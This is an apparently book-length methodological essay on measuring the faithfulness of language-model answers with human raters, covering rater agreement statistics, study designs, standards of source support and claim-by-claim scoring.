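One rater can be nearly enough if the rubric leaves little to judge. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) gave six models 30 patient descriptions, each in English and Polish. Two physicians independently scored each of the 360 responses out of 24. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.972 for one physician and 0.986 for the average of both, so the second physician barely improved reliability.

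The rubric split the scoring of each response into small decisions. A model had to propose three diagnoses, and each could earn 1 point for being plausible and up to 2 points apiece for the evidence in favor, the evidence against and the choice of further tests. The final diagnosis was worth 2 points, and the decision on whether to send the patient to a hospital was worth 1. For every patient, the raters had a written key with the acceptable diagnoses, arguments and tests, so they mostly had to check whether an item in the key appeared in the response.

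The models' average scores also ranged from about 11 to 19, and a spread that wide raises any ICC. But the raters gave the same total to 235 of the 360 responses and differed by only 1 or 2 points on most of the others.

Much of the judgment took place before the scoring, when two physicians wrote the key and a third checked it. Other physicians might have accepted different diagnoses or required different tests, which would have changed both raters' scores. The ICC doesn't measure that uncertainty. A second physician also had to score everything before we could know that one would have been enough.

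Detailed instructions don't guarantee such agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 using a rubric, specific criteria and a reference answer that deserved a 5. They still differed by two points or more on about 17% of the responses. They usually agreed on which responses were poor but often disagreed about which were very good. They probably agreed less than the physicians because they had to turn a general impression of quality into a number, whereas the physicians added up small items. CrossChapterQA also used a detailed rubric, but its ICC for one rater was only 0.29.

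### Ten experts in ten subjects

Studies that cover several fields often recruit one expert for each. Peskoff and Stewart recruited ten, in subjects as different as radiology, opera and ballroom dance. Each expert wrote five common questions and five specialized ones, then rated both chatbots' answers. The chatbots are long out of date, but newer studies can have the same problem of relying on one expert per field.

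The survey had no common standard of accuracy. When asked whether the soprano Maria Callas was American, one chatbot said no but noted that she was born in New York, and the opera expert gave it a 1. The other said yes and got only a 2. The geoarchaeologist gave a 4 to an answer that was "basic but generally correct". If one subject has a lower average than another, the chatbots may know less about it or its expert may be stricter, and it is impossible to tell which from these scores. Peskoff and Stewart warn that the responses are not necessarily comparable across experts and urge caution with the averages.

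Their confidence intervals do take the experts into account. The method draws ten experts at random from the ten, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and averages all the scores those experts gave. Repeating this many times shows how much the average depends on who took part. The resulting interval reflects differences in leniency and in subject, though ten experts are few for this purpose. With only one expert, every draw would produce the same person, so the method could not measure those differences.

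Some comparisons from the survey are less affected by how strictly each expert scored. Answers to specialized questions scored only 0.16 points lower for accuracy than answers to common ones. Every expert rated both kinds, so a strict expert lowered both averages equally.

### When no two people rate the same answer

Using several raters doesn't solve the problem if each rates different answers and the analysis can't separate their standards. In *AquiLLM*, Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested a RAG system that answers questions from an astronomy group's own documents. Five astronomers each asked it the same ten questions up to three times and rated each answer's faithfulness from 1 to 5. They rated 141 answers in total, and no two astronomers rated the same one. The form didn't describe what each number meant.

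Ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.90. The system may have given better answers on some attempts than on others, or some astronomers may have been stricter. Boscoe and colleagues call these two explanations "completely confounded" and don't report a reliability coefficient.

When only one astronomer rated an answer, no analysis could separate the answer's quality from that astronomer's opinion of it, but the ratings together could still give some evidence of leniency. Each astronomer rated up to 30 answers to the same ten questions. If the system treated everyone alike, the quality of its answers should nearly even out over that many attempts, and a large gap between two astronomers' averages would be a sign that one was stricter. That assumption might not hold, because the astronomers noticed inconsistent behavior between attempts and wondered whether the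 system's memory played a part.

The ratings averaged 3.80 with a standard deviation of 1.24, so the usual standard error is about 0.10. If the astronomers' leniency varied by half a point, the true standard error would be about 0.25, even before allowing for the small number of questions.

The study's main finding is more reliable. Answers to questions that required looking up a fact averaged 4.17, and answers to questions that required comparing models or results averaged 2.97. The same five people rated both kinds, so differences in their leniency largely cancel out. But the first average is based on only four questions and the second on only three.

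### One result under each grader

If two people have graded the same replies, a study can check whether its conclusion depends on which of them it uses. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, did this for a small experiment on false notices, such as a message demanding a fee. Two language models each saw 20 notices, with and without a warning that included an example of misinformation. Graders who didn't know whether a model had received the warning then decided whether its reply acted on the false claim. The researchers calculated how much the warning reduced the odds of this happening:

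| Whose grades | Odds divided by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders, with disagreements resolved | 3.97 | 0.008 |
| First grader only | 3.50 | 0.016 |
| Second grader only | 3.09 | 0.029 |

Either grader alone would have led to the same conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 1.40 to 11.24, so the small number of notices created far more uncertainty than the choice of grader.

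The check covers only half of the 80 replies behind these figures. A single person graded all the replies from one of the two models, so those grades are the same in every row. The result might have changed more if a second person had graded them too.

The form of the question also helped the graders agree. They originally used three grades: 0 if the reply didn't go along with the claim, 1 if it endorsed the claim, and 2 if it told the user to do something harmful. On 60 replies from one model they disagreed 18 times, and kappa was 0.536. Only two of those disagreements were about whether the grade should be 0 or higher, and kappa for that yes-or-no question was 0.933, so Kanaan and colleagues based their result on it. They chose the yes-or-no version after seeing the grades, so agreement in a new study might be somewhat lower.

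### Findings that readers can check

Some findings from a single expert don't depend on how lenient the expert is. In the AquiLLM study, a comparison of two methods for estimating the distances of galaxies gave the ratio between their biases as 2.4, when the source supported 1.2. A strict expert and a lenient one might deduct different numbers of points for this error, but anyone with the document can confirm it.

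This is a good reason to ask for a written explanation with every score. Boscoe and colleagues required one, and they say most of what they learned about why answers failed came from these explanations, even though their rating form had no detailed rubric. The explanations show that a type of error occurs but not how often, because another expert might have found errors that this one missed.

One annotator's labels can also support a modest conclusion about whether a system works. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) tested a program that judges whether a text complies with the law. Its classifications of all 15 test texts matched a single annotator's labels. They calculated that a perfect result on 15 texts is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 80%. That calculation assumes the labels are correct, and no second annotator checked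 them. But the violations were blatant, including a threat to launch cyberattacks, so a second annotator would probably have agreed. They conclude that the test shows the program works as designed but doesn't measure its accuracy in realistic conditions.

### Hidden repeats

An expert working alone can still measure their own consistency by scoring some answers twice without being told which ones, as the crowd workers did in the slider experiment. Suppose ten of the 50 answers are repeated, and the differences between the first and second scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Both scores contain error, so the standard deviation of the error in a single score is 12 ÷ √2, or about 8.5 points. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 15 points.

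The repeat ratings add 20% to the expert's work. They need to come late enough that the expert has forgotten the first score, which is harder to ensure with a long, memorable answer than with a single translated sentence.

Having an expert score the same answers twice can't show whether the expert is too strict, too lenient or consistently mistaken. A strict expert will be strict both times, and one who wrongly believes that the source supports a claim will probably believe it again. Consistent scores are therefore no evidence that another expert would agree. But if an expert can't reproduce their own scores, those scores are unlikely to match anyone else's.

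### A second rater on part of the answers

The next quickest remedy is to have a second expert score a random subset. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) reports a project in which a single human judge made 69 rulings in about three and a half hours, or three minutes each. At that pace, a second opinion on 20 of them would have taken one more hour. Long answers with long sources take more time, and the second expert also has to learn the rubric.

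The subset given to a second expert has to be random. If the first expert selects the answers they found difficult, the two will seem to agree less than they really do. The subset also has to include enough answers for each criterion. In Sadi and colleagues' study, both raters scored 600 of 5,620 responses, but only 120 of those bore on correctness.

Suppose two experts both score a subset of 15 answers, and the residual in each expert's scores has a variance of 150. The difference between their scores for one answer then has a standard deviation of √300, or 17.3 points, around the gap in their leniency. The standard error of the estimated gap is 17.3 ÷ √15, or 4.5 points, so a gap of 10 points would probably show up in the subset, but a gap of 5 might not.

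A second expert is more useful for revealing differences in leniency than for ruling them out. If leniency varies between experts by 10 points, two experts chosen at random will be within 5 points of each other more than a quarter of the time. A team that recruited such a pair might conclude that leniency hardly matters, even though a third expert could be 15 points stricter than both.

### Independent scores and adjudication

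Experts should score the answers separately before discussing them. If they talk first, one may persuade the other, and their agreement will partly be one opinion counted twice. They can discuss the rubric and a few practice answers beforehand, as long as the practice answers stay out of the reliability calculation.

Rescoring after low agreement raises a similar difficulty. When Sadi and colleagues' two raters judged how certain the models sounded, their kappa was 0.498. As their protocol allowed, they reread the definitions and rescored everything on that criterion, and kappa rose to 1.0. The second set of labels may well be better, but the first kappa is closer to the agreement we should expect from a new rater given the same instructions, so reporting both is useful.

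In adjudication, a third person settles disagreements between two raters. This adds little work because that person sees only a fraction of the answers. In the English–Polish study, a third physician reviewed the 18 responses on which the first two differed most, by 3 to 8 points, and the third score replaced the average of the first two. The team calculated its ICC before making these replacements. This is the right order because adjudication removes the disagreements that the ICC is supposed to measure.

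The adjudicator also has their own standard. Kanaan and colleagues tested for this by giving their adjudicator 20 replies, including ten that the first two graders had already agreed on, without revealing which ten. The team had decided to accept the adjudicator's grades only if they matched the agreed ones on those ten replies, and they did.

Adjudication can't correct an error that both raters made, because the adjudicator sees only the answers on which they disagreed. It would not have caught the mislabeled clarification requests in *Wrong with Confidence*. To look for shared errors, teams can also have the adjudicator check a few random answers on which the raters agreed, using the rubric.

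Dropping the disputed answers is easier but worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* excluded the 17% of responses on which annotators differed by two points or more. The remaining scores are more consistent, but they no longer represent the full set, and the hardest responses to judge are probably missing.

### More answers or more raters

A team that can afford a fixed number of scores has to decide how many answers to include and how many experts should rate each one. For an average score, with the work shared equally among the experts, the formula is

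variance of the average = V(raters) ÷ number of experts + V(answers) ÷ number of answers + V(residual) ÷ number of scores

If the number of scores and the number of experts are fixed, only the middle term can change, and it is smallest when every score goes to a different answer. The next table assumes 100 scores and variances of 100 for raters, 250 for answers and 150 for the residual:

| Design | Standard error |
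|---|---|
| One expert scores 100 answers | 10.2 |
| Two experts both score the same 50 answers | 7.5 |
| Five experts all score the same 20 answers | 5.8 |
| Five experts score 20 different answers each | 4.9 |
| Ten experts score 10 different answers each | 3.7 |

The best designs have only one rating per answer, but they are very different from a study with one rater because several experts each rate some of the answers. These designs require recruiting and training more people, which the table leaves out.

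Riley and colleagues reached the same recommendation from data. They simulated many small studies by drawing from nearly 140,000 ratings. For each pair of studies, they checked whether systems that differed significantly in the first were in the same order in the second. For a fixed budget, they recommend collecting one rating per item and dividing the work equally among raters. They also strongly recommend giving all the systems' outputs for the same input to the same rater, so that the rater's leniency and tastes in that subject affect every system. They caution that other tasks may have different sources of error.

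Other simulations, by contrast, favour having more raters per item over having more items. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues varied both numbers using data on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. About 1,000 ratings could be enough to tell a model from a slightly worse copy, but this nearly always required more than ten raters per item. An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that fewer items with more ratings each could give more reproducible results for less work.

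The studies conflict largely because they were designed to measure different things. Korn and Welty, who worked on *Forest vs Tree*, explain that more items help when only the majority opinion matters, and more raters help when the range of opinion matters. Three people can't show how a whole population divides over whether a comment is toxic. A study of faithfulness usually needs an average, which favors spreading the experts over different answers. But if researchers want to know how far experts disagree about a borderline inference, they need many experts to rate the same answer.

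A study in which only one expert scores each answer also cannot directly measure agreement between experts, but having two experts score a few of the answers makes this possible with little loss of precision. Suppose five experts give 20 scores each. If they cover 90 answers instead of 100, with ten of them scored by two experts each, the standard error rises from 4.90 to 4.95, and the team can compare its experts directly on those ten answers.

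## When a source supports a statement

Raters can score faithfulness only if they know what counts as support. A source may state a claim outright, imply it, leave it open or contradict it. Raters who disagree about which of these count as support will give the same answer different scores.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets it if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, [statement]". Suppose a source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968. A reader would accept "According to the source, Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out", although the source never mentions his age.

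Formally, a statement s, read as of time t, is attributable to passages P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters for a statement like "Harrison died over 15 years ago", which became true only in 2016. The definition doesn't set the level of confidence, so each study has to choose its own.

Before looking at the source, the rater has to work out what the statement means in context. In the invented drug trial, claim 3 ("That is nearly twice the placebo rate") can be understood only after reading claim 2. It means that the share of patients with less pain was nearly twice as high on the drug as on placebo. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source during this step because raters who can see it tend to use it to fill in whatever the answer left unclear.

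The rater then opens the source and checks everything in the statement. The instructions suggest asking whether the source's author would consider the statement accurate. A statement is unsupported if it is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context, or changes even a small detail. For example, a source that dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904 does not support the statement that it opened in "late 1904".

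### Stricter and looser standards

Logical entailment is a stricter standard, under which the claim cannot be false if the source is true. A much looser standard requires only that the source not contradict the claim. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write R ⊨ c if a reference text R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts c. The standards differ on the many claims that meet neither condition.

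The trial's source text reads: "The trial enrolled 120 adults. Pain fell in 54 of the 80 who took the drug and in 14 of the 40 who took placebo. Children were not tested." The answer's five claims fare as follows:

| Claim | Entailed | "According to the source" | Not contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial enrolled 120 adults | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. About two-thirds of those on the drug had less pain | yes | yes | yes |
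| 3. That is nearly twice the placebo rate | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. The drug is safe for children | no | no | yes |
| 5. It is taken by mouth | no | no | yes |

Checking claims 2 and 3 requires arithmetic but no outside facts. A rater still has to decide how much rounding "about" and "nearly" allow.

The loosest standard accepts claim 4, the most dangerous of the five. "Children were not tested" does not contradict "The drug is safe for children", because an untested drug may turn out to be safe. But a rater could reasonably call claim 4 contradicted if they think the answer means "The trial showed that the drug is safe for children", which the source does contradict. The standard also accepts claim 5, because the source doesn't mention how patients take the drug. A three-sentence source contradicts very little, so this standard would accept almost any claim.

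Entailment and the "according to" test give the same result for all five claims, but some statements pass only the first test and others pass only the second. Most readers would accept that pain did not fall in the other 26 patients on the drug, but a strict logician could object that "pain fell in 54 of the 80" would still be true if it had fallen in 60. "Pain fell in at least one person who took the drug" follows logically, though the researchers who ran the trial would hardly call it an accurate account of their results. The "according to" test is closer to what users need, although it relies on a reader's judgment.

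### Hard cases

If a source reads "The drug may reduce pain" and the answer reads "The drug reduces pain," the answer has dropped a hedge and fails the "according to" test. Adding a hedge is a smaller fault. "The drug may reduce pain" follows logically from "The drug reduces pain" but understates the finding. A rubric can settle most such cases by requiring the answer to express as much doubt as the source.

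A true sentence can also mislead by what it omits. Every short answer leaves something out, so an omission counts against support only if it gives the reader a false belief about the source. Suppose the source is "Pain fell in most patients, but the trial stopped early after two had strokes" and the answer is "Pain fell in most patients." That answer is fine for someone who asked only whether pain fell, but someone who asked how the trial went will think it went well.

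An answer can mislead even if the source supports each of its sentences. If the answer reads "Two patients had strokes. They received the drug", a reader may think the strokes came first. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries instead of separate sentences.

A quotation out of context can present a claim that the source only reports as the source's own. Suppose a journal article contains the lines "The company calls the drug a miracle cure. Our results do not bear this out." The article does not support "The drug is a miracle cure", even though it contains nearly all of those words. It does support "The company calls the drug a miracle cure", but an answer that said only this would mislead by omitting the article's own finding.

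Some sources contradict themselves. If a report on a drug trial gives 120 patients in its summary and 112 in its results table, a reader could accept either number as "according to the source". Entailment can't serve as the test of support here, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement, including that the drug is safe for children. The best answer gives both figures and points out the conflict. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) found many inconsistent source passages while collecting model-written summaries for human annotation in *FaithBench*, and removed them. A system in real use can't avoid the problem this way, because a company's files may well contain both an old policy and its replacement.

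A claim may also rest on passages that are chapters apart. For example, chapter 2 of a novel might introduce Anna's brother as the village doctor, and in chapter 30 the village doctor might sign a false certificate. Together, these passages seem to support the claim that Anna's brother signed it, but a rater who knows the whole book may remember that a new doctor arrived in chapter 20. A rater who sees only chapter 30 will find no support for the claim. Rejecting such a claim takes more work than accepting it, because the rater has to make sure that no other passage supports it.

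Finally, readers need some background knowledge to understand most sources. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that depended on knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are names for the same football club. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the answer was about Ann Veneman but the source called her only "Veneman". Three of five raters decided that the source did not support the answer.

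A rater may use knowledge that explains the source's words, such as that a placebo is a dummy treatment, but not knowledge that adds facts, such as that the drug comes as a tablet. The line isn't always clear. For example, a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

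Rashkin and colleagues told their non-specialist raters to set aside any source that took expertise to understand. In a study with expert raters, the "ordinary reader" could instead be someone from the source's intended audience.

### How often raters split

Some datasets have special labels for doubtful cases. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed and had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in this kind of error, mark every passage that seemed unsupported. They used three labels:

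| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Benign | Clearly unsupported, but a reader would accept or welcome it because it is true or reasonable |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is unsupported |
| Unwanted | Clearly unsupported and not benign |

Claim 5 would be benign if the drug is a tablet, and claim 4 would be unwanted. The "benign" label makes a judgment of faithfulness depend partly on correctness, because annotators have to know whether an unsupported statement is true. For instance, if the source contains the error "water has a smell", the statement "water is odorless" is true but contradicts the source. Whether the statement is benign depends on whether the reader would welcome the correction.

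Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.748 for the labels "consistent" (no unsupported content) and "unwanted". It fell to 0.679 when benign cases counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when questionable ones also formed their own category. The annotators first worked independently and then discussed their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as 0. The published figures appear to come from after the discussion, so they probably overstate how closely independent raters would agree.

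The treatment of doubtful cases also changes how models compare. The table gives the share of summaries that count as unfaithful for two of the ten models:

| What counts as unfaithful | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 39% | 49% |
| Unwanted or questionable | 52% | 62% |
| Unwanted, questionable or benign | 66% | 84% |

Claude ranks fourth by the first definition and ties for seventh by the last, because it often added material that the annotators considered benign.

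Seo and colleagues looked for doubtful cases in 14 existing datasets. They had four language models check 1,749 statements against their sources. Two people then examined each of the 344 statements for which a model had given a seemingly sound argument against the original human label, taking about four minutes on average. At first they agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second look, the team classed 159 statements as ambiguous and 117 as mislabeled, or 9.1% and 6.7% of the 1,749.

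The most common cause of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect information in the source (38%), followed by vague or ambiguous wording (30%), background knowledge (20%) and numerical precision (10%). The 9.1% figure is a minimum because nobody inspected the statements on which the models and the original label agreed. The team had also filtered out about 42% of the material beforehand, mostly because the statements were too unclear to verify on their own.

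*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates two reasons for doubt, with one label for ambiguous sentences and another for sentences that a rater can verify only by combining the document with outside knowledge. Some doubt is unrelated to the source. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the annotator could mark a sentence "unclear / fragment" if it contained no complete claim, and did so for 2% to 11% of the sentences from three datasets and 54% of those from a fourth.

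Raters can also agree almost perfectly. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests whether manuscripts support peer reviewers' claims about them, two annotators reached a kappa of about 0.96. Rashkin and colleagues' trained raters had alphas of 0.69 to 0.79 on four datasets. They agreed less closely with two of the researchers, who rated 50 examples from each of two datasets (alphas of 0.54 and 0.61). The researchers were stricter, mostly where the source or the answer was vague. Bao's and Seo's teams deliberately looked for difficult material, so we can't infer from their figures how often raters would disagree about ordinary answers.

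### Texts that experts read differently

A rubric can include rules for hedges and background knowledge, but it can't settle what an ambiguous text means. Suppose a novel ends with two estranged sisters eating a meal in silence. One critic sees a reconciliation and another sees defeat, and both cite the same page. A rule that accepts only what the text states outright would make the critics agree, but it would also reject most literary criticism.

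Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, studied a milder form of the problem. Five language models each wrote one-sentence interpretations of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Four trained raters scored 60 interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters scoring each interpretation. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.49 for both nuance and coherence. These figures are approximate because the version of the ICC the researchers used assumes that the same raters score every item.

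One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot." A model interpreted this as astonishment, and the raters gave the interpretation an average of 4.9 out of 5 across the three criteria. An automatic checker gave it only 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly stated astonishment. The raters were judging what the speaker conveyed, and by the "according to" test their reading is the better one.

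The novel's ending is harder because the critics agree about the words and the context but disagree about the meaning. An answer can stay neutral by presenting a reading as an interpretation. "The sisters reconcile" is a stronger claim than "The last scene can be read as a reconciliation", which a critic who prefers another reading could still accept. Raters can then judge whether the text permits the reading, and they are more likely to agree about that than about the meaning.

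If the experts still disagree, the study should report how many took each side. When three of five experts accept an interpretation and two reject it, the average is 60%, but none of them thinks the text gives it 60% support.

### An author's texts and an author's views

Scoring an answer against a philosopher's books is different from scoring it against what the philosopher thinks. An early experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this. In 2022, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser further trained GPT-3, a now long-outdated OpenAI model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023). Dennett and the model then answered the same ten questions, and 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set of five. They succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers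 had expected at least 80%.

One question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on beliefs. Five experts picked this answer, and eleven picked one in which the model wrote that we could build such a robot and that some robots already have beliefs and desires.

Dennett's real answer seemed to conflict with some of his early work, which readers could take as generous about when to credit machines with beliefs. Dennett later told the researchers that he should have added a sentence explaining that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, whose behavior we can predict by attributing beliefs to them.

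A rater with only the early essays as a source might therefore find support for the model's answer, while a rater with Dennett's reply as the source would reject it. Neither would be mistaken, because their sources differ. Even Dennett's reply may not fully represent his views, since he considered it incomplete. Instructions to raters should specify whether an answer has to match a particular text, the author's work as a whole or the author's current opinion.

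The experiment measured how well people could recognize Dennett's answers, which is a poor guide to either kind of fidelity. The experts did best on two questions about fellow philosophers, where Dennett's use of the names "Dave" and "Jerry" revealed which answers were his. The model answered without being given any passages, so there was no specific source to check its answers against. Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that the model did not reliably represent Dennett's views.

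### Support and actual use

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from that source. For example, a model might write that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, then find a retrieved document that agrees and cite it.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally affected it. "Faithful" usually has a different meaning in expert rating. *HumaniBench*, for instance, specifies that its faithfulness score concerns only whether the image and text support the response.

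Wallat and colleagues looked for citations that a model had added after the fact. They tested Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model first answered questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had chosen it at random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

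The researchers take this as evidence that the model often cites by matching words. But the 57% figure comes from passages they had altered, so it doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfounded. Some of the relevant passages may have supported the statement before the researchers added the phrase. A model that cites the wrong passage may still have taken its answer from another retrieved passage rather than from memory.

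An expert who reads only the answer and its source can't tell whether the model used the source or answered from memory, because the model would write "Berlin" and cite the same document either way. A user who wants to verify one answer only needs the source to support it. Whether the model used the source matters when the documents change. If a correction to the drug trial is published, a model that answers from memory may go on giving the old figure.

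A developer can test whether a model uses the source by changing the source and asking again. If "54 of the 80" becomes "24 of the 80", a model that relies on the source should now report that pain fell in 30% of patients on the drug. If it still writes "about two-thirds", the figure comes from somewhere else.

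## Checking an answer claim by claim

One sentence of an answer can contain both supported and unsupported claims, and a rater who gives the whole answer a single faithfulness score has to weigh them against each other. The alternative is to judge the claims separately and count them:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone.
3. Find the passage of the source text that bears on it.
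4. Label the claim supported, partly supported or unsupported.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared clause-by-clause judgments of long summaries by language models with ratings of whole summaries. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

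### Where to split

The score depends on what counts as support and on where one claim ends and the next begins. The answer about the invented drug trial can get at least three scores:

| Rule | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only explicit statements count | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Simple inference counts | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Simple inference counts, and claims 2 and 3 are one claim | 2 of 4 | 50% |

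The source text states only claim 1 outright, and claims 2 and 3 require arithmetic. In the last row, the answer and the standard of support are the same as in the row above, but "About two-thirds of those on the drug had less pain, nearly twice the placebo rate" counts as one claim instead of two, which lowers the score by 10 points.

Splitting further doesn't solve this, because there is no obvious place to stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence splits into one claim for each state, but one could then extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

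Most recent studies leave the splitting to a claim extractor, a program that uses a language model to list an answer's claims. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four of them, including their own, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. All four used the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions:

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content covered |
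|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore. About 3,000 of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, and a rater who marks one of these unsupported penalizes the answer for the extractor's mistake. VeriScore made few such mistakes but left out nearly half of the checkable content. Two studies that both report "80% of claims supported" may therefore have counted very different sets of claims.

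Some of the gap comes from sentences with nothing to check, such as advice or opinion. DnD and SAFE have no instructions for these sentences and extracted claims from nearly all of them. People don't always agree on which sentences have nothing to check. Three annotators familiar with language technology marked whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

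Claimify works in three stages. It first drops sentences with nothing to check and trims opinion from the rest. It then checks for ambiguity, and finally splits each remaining sentence into claims. For example, a sentence that credits AI with progress in two fields "at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company advanced in both fields or in only one of them. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking a claim that isn't in the answer. But discarded sentences can't lower the score, so a study that uses Claimify should report how many there were.

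### Making a claim stand alone

Claim 3 of the drug answer depends on claim 2, so it has to become something like "The share of patients with less pain was nearly twice as high on the drug as on placebo."

A claim can also look complete but lack context. If a document collection covers two trials, a rater may check "About two-thirds of those on the drug had less pain" against the wrong one. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that people can't reliably judge in advance how much context a claim needs. They had a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on the original and the fuller version, and compared the verdicts. When they used Google, the verdict changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of the other extractors' claims. Some of those changes probably came from the two searches finding different pages, so the figures may overstate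 how often missing context matters.

### Finding the passage

With a three-sentence source, the rater just reads it. The stories in one of the two collections that Krishna and colleagues used ran to about 5,000 words, and highlighting the likely passages seemed an obvious way to save time. The researchers tested this by planting errors in 50 clauses and mixing them with 50 sound ones:

| Highlighting | Accuracy | Median time per clause |
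|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48.2 seconds |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40.4 seconds |

Highlights sped up checking only for the first few clauses of a summary. After that, the annotators knew the story. Most said they had to read the whole source anyway, and nearly all searched it for keywords, especially before marking something as wrong.

The reliability of an "unsupported" label depends on that search. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that their annotators had marked unsupported in one system's biographies and found that three of the labels were wrong. In one case, the evidence that a man had worked for a newspaper was on the newspaper's Wikipedia page rather than his own.

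### Labeling the claims

The validation study in *ragR* is a good model for this step because it fixed the list of claims before anyone judged them. A language model split 90 answers into 383 statements. Two annotators then marked each statement 1 if the five retrieved passages supported it, even in different words, and 0 if they did not. For borderline cases, they were instructed to rely on the most literal evidence on the screen, use their own best judgment and leave a note if they wished.

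That protocol has no label for partial support. Min and colleagues also omit one, because they consider its definition subjective and think smaller claims make it unnecessary. But no splitter separates every claim, so raters need a rule for scoring compound claims. Suppose an extractor merges claims 2 and 5 of the drug answer into "About two-thirds of those who took the drug by mouth had less pain". The source supports half of that. The answer then scores 50% if partial support gets no credit, 62.5% if it gets half credit, and 75% if it gets full credit. In a related task, checking the statements in a reference answer, the *ragR* protocol gave no credit to a compound statement if an important part lacked support.

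### From labels to a score

Min and colleagues define the score of an answer y as

f(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ I(a)

where A is the list of claims in y, and I(a) is 1 if the source supports claim a and 0 if it doesn't. A system's score is the average of f(y) over all the answers it gave, leaving out the prompts it declined to answer. The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that every claim matters equally, and that the source neither conflicts with itself nor repeats itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but a novel or a set of conflicting medical studies would not.

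Averaging each answer's share of supported claims can give a different result from pooling the claims across answers. If the source supports 3 of 5 claims in one answer and 18 of 20 in another, the average is 75% and the pooled share is 84%. A study could also report the share of answers in which every claim is supported, which is 0% in this example.

Claims that don't belong in the answer need a rule too. The annotators of the biographies could mark a fact "irrelevant", which meant that they didn't check it. The published scores work out only if those facts stayed in the total, where they count the same as unsupported ones:

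| System | Published score | Score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | about 49% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | about 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | about 85% |

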